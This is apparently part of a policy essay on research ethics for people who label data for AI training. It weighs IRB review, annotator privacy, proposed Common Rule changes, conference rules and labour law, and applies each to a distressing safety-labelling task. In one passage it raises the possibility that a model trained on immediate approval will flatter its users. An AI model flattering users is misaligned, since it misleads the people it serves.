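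Researchers can be just as open about the limits of their evidence without an ethics review. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people recruited internally compared a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. The team didn't seek ethics approval because it considered the risk minimal. It also said the comparison wasn't designed as a statistically powered evaluation, meaning one large enough to detect a difference reliably. The main weakness of this evidence is the small number of annotators, which ethics approval wouldn't have changed.

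Preregistration deals with selective reporting better than IRB review does. Before they see any labels, researchers publish a dated plan stating how many annotators they will recruit, whom they will exclude and how they will analyse the results. An IRB protocol is also dated, but it is usually private and need not commit researchers to a particular analysis. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the researchers decided which comparisons to use for testing after they had measured how consistent people were. Their reason was sound, but a published plan would have shown whether the choice depended on the results. Preregistration can't fix a study that asks a confusing question or recruits unsuitable people.

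Dataset documentation helps readers notice those faults by describing the annotators, their instructions and the checks on their work. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want similar records for AI judges, including the exact model version and prompts. However, researchers write the documentation themselves, and often nobody checks it.

An outside audit can test whether a developer's account is true. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a double-blind evaluation of a Gemini Flash Lite model with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organisations. They use confidential test questions inside a cryptographically protected environment so that nobody can later train a model on them, but this wouldn't reveal careless human grading. To check the grading, an auditor would need the annotators' instructions, the excluded labels and a sample of answers to regrade.

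For harmless comparisons of chatbot answers, good documentation and annotator-level results would probably improve the evidence more than ethics review would. But for red-teaming, review may be necessary to protect the annotators, whether or not it improves the data.

### The privacy cost of annotator-level data

Publishing more about annotators can expose them, especially when there are few of them. *RideWay* reports that its annotators were aged 18 to 35, lived in China or the United States, and were 66.7% female and 33.3% male. Those percentages would fit a group of three. If there were only three, colleagues could probably identify the man, and publishing each person's labels would show those colleagues how often he had disagreed with the others.

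Other teams disclose less. For *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers collected only a general profile of their three graduate students and did not record attributes such as political views. *PRISM* (2026, unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name) gives agreement statistics only for its annotators as a group. Disclosing less protects the annotators, but readers can't calculate a design effect from such figures.

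Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting annotators' characteristics, such as age, gender and political orientation, when a task is subjective, because these may affect the labels. They also warn that researchers shouldn't be pressured to collect sensitive data when it is unnecessary or unsafe. For example, an annotator's politics may matter when judging whether an answer about immigration is neutral, but not when checking a date.

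Researchers can avoid much of the conflict by calculating the intraclass correlation themselves and publishing it with the number of labels per annotator. If others need the individual labels, the team can release them under random codes without demographic details, and share the full file only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone. Random codes hide annotators' identities better when the data contains only clicks than when it contains written answers, since Geva and colleagues could often tell who had written a text from the text alone.

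Annotators should also know about any release of their labels before they start. A team that promised to keep the labels private can't later publish them for others to check without breaking that promise. Ethics review could improve the evidence, because a board can make sure that the consent form covers sharing.

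## Arguments and proposals for changing the rules

The Common Rule rarely binds the companies that pay for human feedback, and where it does apply, boards disagree about which annotators are human subjects. Someone who wants research rules to cover feedback collection could argue as follows:

1. People whom others expose to risk in order to produce knowledge deserve independent protection.
2. Developers expose annotators to risk in this way when they collect feedback.
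3. Existing laws leave a gap in annotators' protection.
4. Ethics review would fill that gap.
5. So feedback collection should count as human subjects research.

### Objections to the premises

Many jobs are more dangerous than taking part in a study, yet a builder doesn't need an ethics committee's approval to send someone onto a roof. *The exceptional ethics of the investigator-subject relationship* (2010) makes this objection to the first premise more generally, arguing that an employer's relationship with an employee seems to resemble an investigator's relationship with a subject in every way that matters ethically, so applying special rules to only one of them is inconsistent.

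*Research Exceptionalism* (2010) accepts that the usual reasons for regulating research more strictly than equally risky activities fail, but offers others: research typically puts people at risk who don't benefit from that risk, and it depends on public trust. The first reason raises the question of when it is acceptable to expose some people to harm for the possible benefit of others, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* considers one of the more fundamental concerns in moral theory.

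These reasons fit medical research better than commercial labelling. A patient who has an extra biopsy for a study may gain nothing from it, whereas an annotator earns money, as the roofer does. The premise is easier to defend if it isn't limited to research. Perhaps anyone who can't judge a job's risks before starting deserves an independent check, but that would include content moderators, whose work isn't research.

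The second premise is false of some projects. Comparing two explanations of why the sky is blue involves almost no risk, and a company may want a better chatbot rather than knowledge. McKee answers the point about knowledge by noting that research can aim to understand how something works, or to test whether certain conditions are enough to produce an effect, without aiming to generalise to a wider population. A lab that tests whether a thousand expert labels can remove a particular fault from its model would be doing research in this sense. This is a good reason to examine the project's ethics, but the Common Rule's definition of research still requires generalizable knowledge. The point about risk has no general answer, so the premise holds only for riskier work such as red-teaming and safety labelling.

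Kaushik and colleagues oppose the third premise and would rely on labour and workplace safety rules to protect annotators who aren't human subjects. Those rules work reasonably well for employees in rich countries, but many annotators are contractors or live elsewhere. *Research Ethics in the Age of Digital Platforms* (Molina, Tubaro and colleagues, 2023) draws on 1,477 survey responses and 57 interviews with people in Spain and Latin America who did small online tasks, such as AI training and academic surveys. When asked for their three main reasons for doing this work, 76% of respondents in Venezuela said that their country's situation prevented them from finding a job, compared with 22% in Spain.

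Molina and colleagues accuse researchers of a double standard, because people who take part in person have internationally recognised rights, while those who take part through a platform have little more than its terms of service. The survey covered users of only one platform, so its percentages may not apply to others. It still shows why someone with no other source of income may be unable to use a right to refuse a task. Platform participants do have less protection, but much of what they lack is protection under labour law.

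The fourth premise is the weakest if "fill" means fill completely. *Human research subjects as human research workers* (Lynch, 2014) argues that the rules for biomedical research are less protective than labour law in several ways. Review boards can also be a poor safeguard. The AAUP, an association of American university teachers, has reported complaints that boards demanded absurd changes, blocked surveys because the questions might embarrass adults, and made inconsistent decisions.

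Review does require someone independent to examine the task before anyone does it, a protection that labour law usually doesn't offer. This is valuable when a single afternoon of work could cause lasting distress. It helps an annotator much less if their main problem is low pay or an unpaid test.

Even if all its premises were true, the argument would support only a narrower conclusion, that someone independent should review feedback work that is likely to cause serious distress. A government could require that review without classifying the work as research, just as it can require safety inspections of a factory.

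### The case against a wider definition

Opponents can point out that annotation is work. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) says in its conference checklist that "work-for-hire annotation" fell below the researchers' institution's threshold for IRB review. The annotators judged whether rewritten safety policies meant the same thing as the originals. It was probably right not to require review, because these judgments were about texts. But hiring people doesn't settle whether they are human subjects, since researchers pay human subjects too.

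A more serious danger of calling annotators research subjects is that companies could use the label to deny them rights as workers. When the US Labor Department proposed new rules on independent contractors in 2026, the Insights Association, which represents market research companies, asked it to state that people who receive incentives for taking part in market research are not employees. The association argued in *Proposed Independent Contractor Status Rules from U S Department of Labor* (2026) that research subjects "are not 'workers'" and don't provide services. A labelling vendor could say the same about people who give their opinion of chatbot answers.

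Any rule that made annotators human subjects should therefore state that they keep their employment rights. Some writers on medical research want to bring the protections for research subjects and employees closer together. *Recognizing Brain Pioneering as Hard Work* describes a proposal by Matt Lamkin and Carl Elliott to make consent agreements resemble employment contracts in some ways.

Opponents can also point out that IRBs don't set wages. Review might even keep pay down. Emily Largent and Holly Fernandez Lynch, whose argument the same article summarises, think that vague guidance on appropriate payment and fear of failing to protect participants have made medical researchers too cautious about paying them. A board could still improve other terms, for instance by requiring payment for unfinished sessions. But boards have no duty to solve low pay, so it would be unwise to rely on them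 for that.

Another objection is that most feedback projects would be exempt, so a wider definition would mainly produce paperwork. This is probably true of comparisons of harmless answers. Supporters can reply that someone has to check whether a project is exempt, and that this brief check would identify the red-teaming projects that need more attention. This reply works only if the person checking is independent, but under OHRP's interpretation of the rule, researchers may be able to check most exemptions themselves.

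Delay is a drawback of board review. In Lambert's example of a six-week labelling contract, the developer adjusts the method in the first few weeks. If the project weren't exempt, the board would have to approve each change before the developer used it, except where someone faced an immediate hazard. If three changes each took a week to approve, the approvals would take up half of the contract. Delay can also harm the public if the labels are meant to make a chatbot safer.

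A board could avoid much of this delay by approving at the start a range of instructions and a daily limit on disturbing material. *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-stage system for health care that matches review to an AI project's maturity and how much it could affect people. A similar system for annotation could let low-risk projects start quickly. Some researchers want less oversight in general. *Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues) calls for restoring the balance between review boards and investigators.

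A wide definition of human subjects research could cover ordinary work that few people would want an ethics board to review. An editor who chooses between two headlines does much the same thing as an annotator who chooses between two answers, and a bank clerk who tries out new software gives the bank useful information.

The definition would need a limit, but each obvious limit has a drawback. Limiting it to information about the annotator would exclude someone who outlines wounds in crime-scene photographs. Limiting it to risky tasks would include that person, but also content moderators and others who aren't involved in research. A risk limit makes more sense in labour law, which doesn't have to distinguish research from other work.

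### Three changes to how research rules apply

Kaushik and colleagues make the most specific proposal for amending the Common Rule. Condition (i) of the definition of a human subject applies when an investigator obtains information through contact with someone and then "uses, studies, or analyzes" it. They would change this to "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases". A team that collected labels and planned to publish them could then need IRB approval even if it removed the annotators' names. Later teams that used the anonymous data wouldn't need approval unless they tried to identify people.

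The amendment is meant to close the loophole in which one team collects the data and another studies the annotators, but the new wording may not do that. Kaushik and colleagues want it to cover any dataset that could be used to ask questions about annotators, whereas the amended sentence would still begin with "about whom". A board that doesn't consider part-of-speech tags to be information about annotators could therefore decide that the rule doesn't cover releasing them. It would be clearer to say that the rule covers releasing data that others could use to study the people who produced it.

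The change could also lead some teams to keep their data private and others to remove the codes that show which labels came from the same person. Without those codes, outsiders can't calculate how much independent evidence the labels provide.

Kaushik and colleagues address their proposal to OHRP, but the office can't amend the Common Rule alone. HHS would have to go through formal rulemaking, and the other agencies would have to adopt the same changes to keep the rule uniform. The last major revision took more than five years, from an advance notice in 2011 to the final text in January 2017.

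Portfolio-level review would address the other loophole, in which a single team splits its study into two protocols. The idea comes from drug development, where a portfolio is a series of trials that share objectives. A board that looked at both protocols together would see that the team was studying people. Boards could start doing this without a new regulation.

Researchers would have to predict what data they will collect and what questions they might use it to answer, which is difficult, so Kaushik and colleagues want them to consult the board again when their plans change. The end of a portfolio is also hard to define, since a company that keeps releasing models might never finish collecting labels. A board could set a date to review the whole series again, but that review would still miss studies by unrelated teams.

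OHRP could act more quickly by explaining what "about" means than by changing the rule. Kaushik and colleagues suggest doing this through a letter to institutions or a list of answers to common questions. Useful guidance would cover a few hard cases, such as a preference between two poems, a rating of factual accuracy and a record of how fast someone worked, and specify which are about the annotator. This would help universities that now give conflicting advice.

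Such guidance needn't conflict with SACHRP's view that boards shouldn't have to ask this question about identifiable private information. OHRP could apply "about" to labels under condition (i) without requiring a separate test for identifiable records under condition (ii). But OHRP has lost much of its capacity to write such guidance.

Research institutions have started to write their own guidance. PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics, belongs to a working group that is preparing checklists for reviewing AI research. These include guidance on when data meet the definition of human subjects research. The group focuses on studies that use or develop AI tools. Even if it issued clear guidance on annotators, that guidance would not be binding, and companies outside the Common Rule could ignore it.

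### McKee's principles and voluntary review

McKee would treat annotators as participants for ethical purposes, whatever their legal status. The proposed framework has four principles. Autonomy, beneficence and justice come from the Belmont Report and the rules that followed it. McKee uses "autonomy" instead of "respect for persons" because the word is already common in AI ethics. McKee adds a fourth principle, accountability, which requires researchers to explain their methods and results, including any problems, to participants, other researchers and the public.

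The fourth principle, accountability, responds to the power of technology companies. A company usually has far more money, legal help and information than the people who label its data. Its commercial interests may also conflict with theirs, for example when the most profitable way to test a model is also the most distressing for them. Accountability makes the company answer for how it handles such conflicts, though it doesn't remove them.

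Under the practical guidelines, researchers should get an independent review before a study and ask colleagues who know the models to look for problems that a review board might miss. During the study, they should be available to answer questions, base pay on a living wage and pay extra if a session runs over. They should also tell people what systems their data will help develop. Afterwards, they should publish details such as who reviewed the study, how they recruited people and how long the work took.

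Any lab could adopt these guidelines immediately. They would most help annotators with the fewest legal protections, such as contractors, who could get an explanation and an outside review without having to prove they are employees. Labs could also adopt them without settling whether a preference is information about the annotator. But a company under pressure to release a model can drop a voluntary commitment, and an annotator generally can't enforce one that isn't in a contract.

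*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that teams follow IRB practices even if they have no IRB or their data collection isn't human subjects research. It points to training courses open to people outside universities. It advises teams to get consent, explain how they will use the data, and warn people about offensive content. It also advises them to set pay by considering wages both where the annotators live and where the research takes place, as well as the risks of the work.

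If a company follows the practices of an IRB without having one, its own managers approve the tasks. A manager can write a good consent form and still approve an unsafe task because the deadline is close. The company could solve part of this problem by hiring an outside review board, as drug companies do, and agreeing in advance not to start a project without the board's approval. The company would still decide which projects to submit, unless it also published a rule about which ones must be reviewed, such as all tasks involving sexual violence.

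### What conferences can require

Conferences have more power over researchers than voluntary guidance does because researchers want to publish. The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook requires authors to pay crowdworkers at least the minimum hourly rate in the workers' region. Authors whose institution has no formal ethics review process can use an informal equivalent, such as review by colleagues. Penalties for breaking the conference's code of ethics can include rejection, withdrawal of a published paper and a report to the author's institution.

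The pay rule gives little protection where minimum wages are very low. When Molina and colleagues conducted their interviews in 2021, Venezuela's minimum wage had fallen to as little as $3.50 a month. The researchers paid Latin American respondents $5.50 for a survey that took 29 minutes on average. A conference could instead require a living wage, as McKee recommends, but it would have to choose how to calculate one for each country.

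Informal review by colleagues is also a weak alternative to an IRB, since they may share the author's interest in publishing. NeurIPS holds itself to a higher standard by sending its own experiments on the peer review process to an IRB.

Enforcement depends mostly on what reviewers notice. NeurIPS (2026) said in its call for ethics reviewers that ethics review happens mainly when the program committee flags a concern, and that the committee alone decides whether to accept a paper. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, for the ACL's language technology conferences, tell reviewers that an incomplete checklist doesn't justify a full ethics review. The ACL also lets authors answer "no" to checklist questions if they justify the answer.

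Completed checklists now appear with accepted papers, starting with EMNLP 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). This makes it easier for outsiders to check authors' answers and spot a "yes" that doesn't mean approval, like the one in *MemArena*.

Software could help conferences find papers that omit annotation details. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent €8,300 using a language model to extract these details, or about €5 for each of the 1,603 papers in their final dataset. The model matched carefully checked human labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. That is accurate enough for conferences to ask authors whether they forgot to report pay or training, but not to reject papers automatically. The researchers oppose using the system to criticise individual papers.

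Conference rules don't affect a company that publishes nothing. Researchers also usually submit a paper after the labelling is finished, so a conference can punish them for underpaying annotators but can't stop a disturbing task before it starts.

### Review before funding

Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, describe a system that intervenes early. At Stanford University, researchers who apply for grants from participating funders must describe how their work could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines comments, asks questions and may request changes. The researchers can't receive the money until they complete the process.

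Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, reports that in its first five years the panel worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in AI-related funding. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. In one case, researchers who wanted to predict whether new chemicals were toxic realised that someone could use their tool to design poisons. They first proposed to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged them to do more, and they later returned for further advice.

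This kind of review could examine effects that an IRB normally can't consider. A panel could ask whether a model trained on immediate approval will flatter its users, or whether a project will replace the translators who label its data. SACHRP wanted HHS to make a similar change by considering harms to groups when it funds AI research. Stanford HAI proposed that the National Science Foundation ask applicants about possible harms to society as well as benefits.

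The figures measure how much the panel reviewed, but not how much harm it prevented, which would require comparing the reviewed projects with similar ones that had no review. The process also wasn't designed to protect annotators. A panel might ask for a fairer dataset without asking how long people would spend reading abuse to create it. Funders could easily add that question. Private labs that fund their own research would remain outside the system, though a lab could require its teams to complete such a review before receiving computing time.

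### Stronger labour law

Labour law could protect annotators at private companies without anyone having to decide whether annotation is research. A legislature could extend minimum pay and safety rules to contractors and require payment for compulsory training and tests. In countries that have put it into national law, the EU's Platform Work Directive already makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status.

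A new law could require something like ethics review for work with disturbing material. A vendor would have to describe the material, the expected daily exposure and the support available. Work could start only after an independent assessor approved the plan, and the assessor could require shorter shifts or reject it. The requirement could apply only above a fixed amount of exposure, so that an occasional offensive answer didn't trigger a review. No trial has established a safe level of exposure, so regulators would have to set a provisional limit and revise it as evidence improved.

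Such a law would have gaps too. Vendors could move the work to countries with weaker rules, unless the law also made the developer responsible for its suppliers. The law might not cover volunteers and unpaid participants. Inspectors would have to learn to assess psychological risks. Labour law also wouldn't deal with a badly worded question or a model that flatters its users.

### One disturbing task under each proposal

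Suppose a private AI lab hires a vendor to compare chatbot answers about suicide and sexual abuse. The vendor recruits 200 contractors in the United States, pays them by the task, and asks them to choose the less harmful answer in each pair. The lab trains a safety model on their choices. It receives no federal money, doesn't study the contractors, and doesn't plan to publish anything. The table covers the case where no state research laws apply to the task.

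| Proposal | Who could adopt it | Effect on this task | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "releases" to the Common Rule | HHS and the other agencies | None | The lab isn't bound by the rule and won't release the labels |
| Portfolio-level review | IRBs | None | No IRB oversees the lab |
| Guidance on "about" | OHRP | None, unless the lab chooses to follow it | Contractors who judge only the answers might still not be human subjects |
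| McKee's principles | The lab and vendor | Independent review, an explanation of the purpose and a living wage, if they adopt the guidelines | Contractors couldn't normally enforce them |
| Voluntary IRB practice | The lab and vendor | Warnings, consent and pay that reflects the risk, if they follow the advice | Nobody independent could stop the task |
| Conference rules | Conference organisers | None | The lab isn't submitting a paper |
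| Ethics and society review | Funders, or the lab for its own projects | None under the present system | Even if the lab adopted it, the panel might overlook distress |
| Stronger labour law | Legislatures | Minimum pay, safer conditions and approval before the work starts, if the law covers contractors and includes such a check | The vendor could move the task abroad |

Small changes to the project would alter some of these results. If the lab submitted a paper to NeurIPS, it would have to show that it had paid at least the local minimum wage and followed a review process or an informal equivalent. If a university used a federal grant to hire the vendor, the university would be engaged in any human subjects research. Whether the contractors' involvement was reviewed could then depend on OHRP's guidance on the word "about".

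For the task as described, only labour law could protect the contractors without the lab's or vendor's agreement. The research rules are still a useful model for that law because they let someone outside the project reject a plan before it harms anyone.
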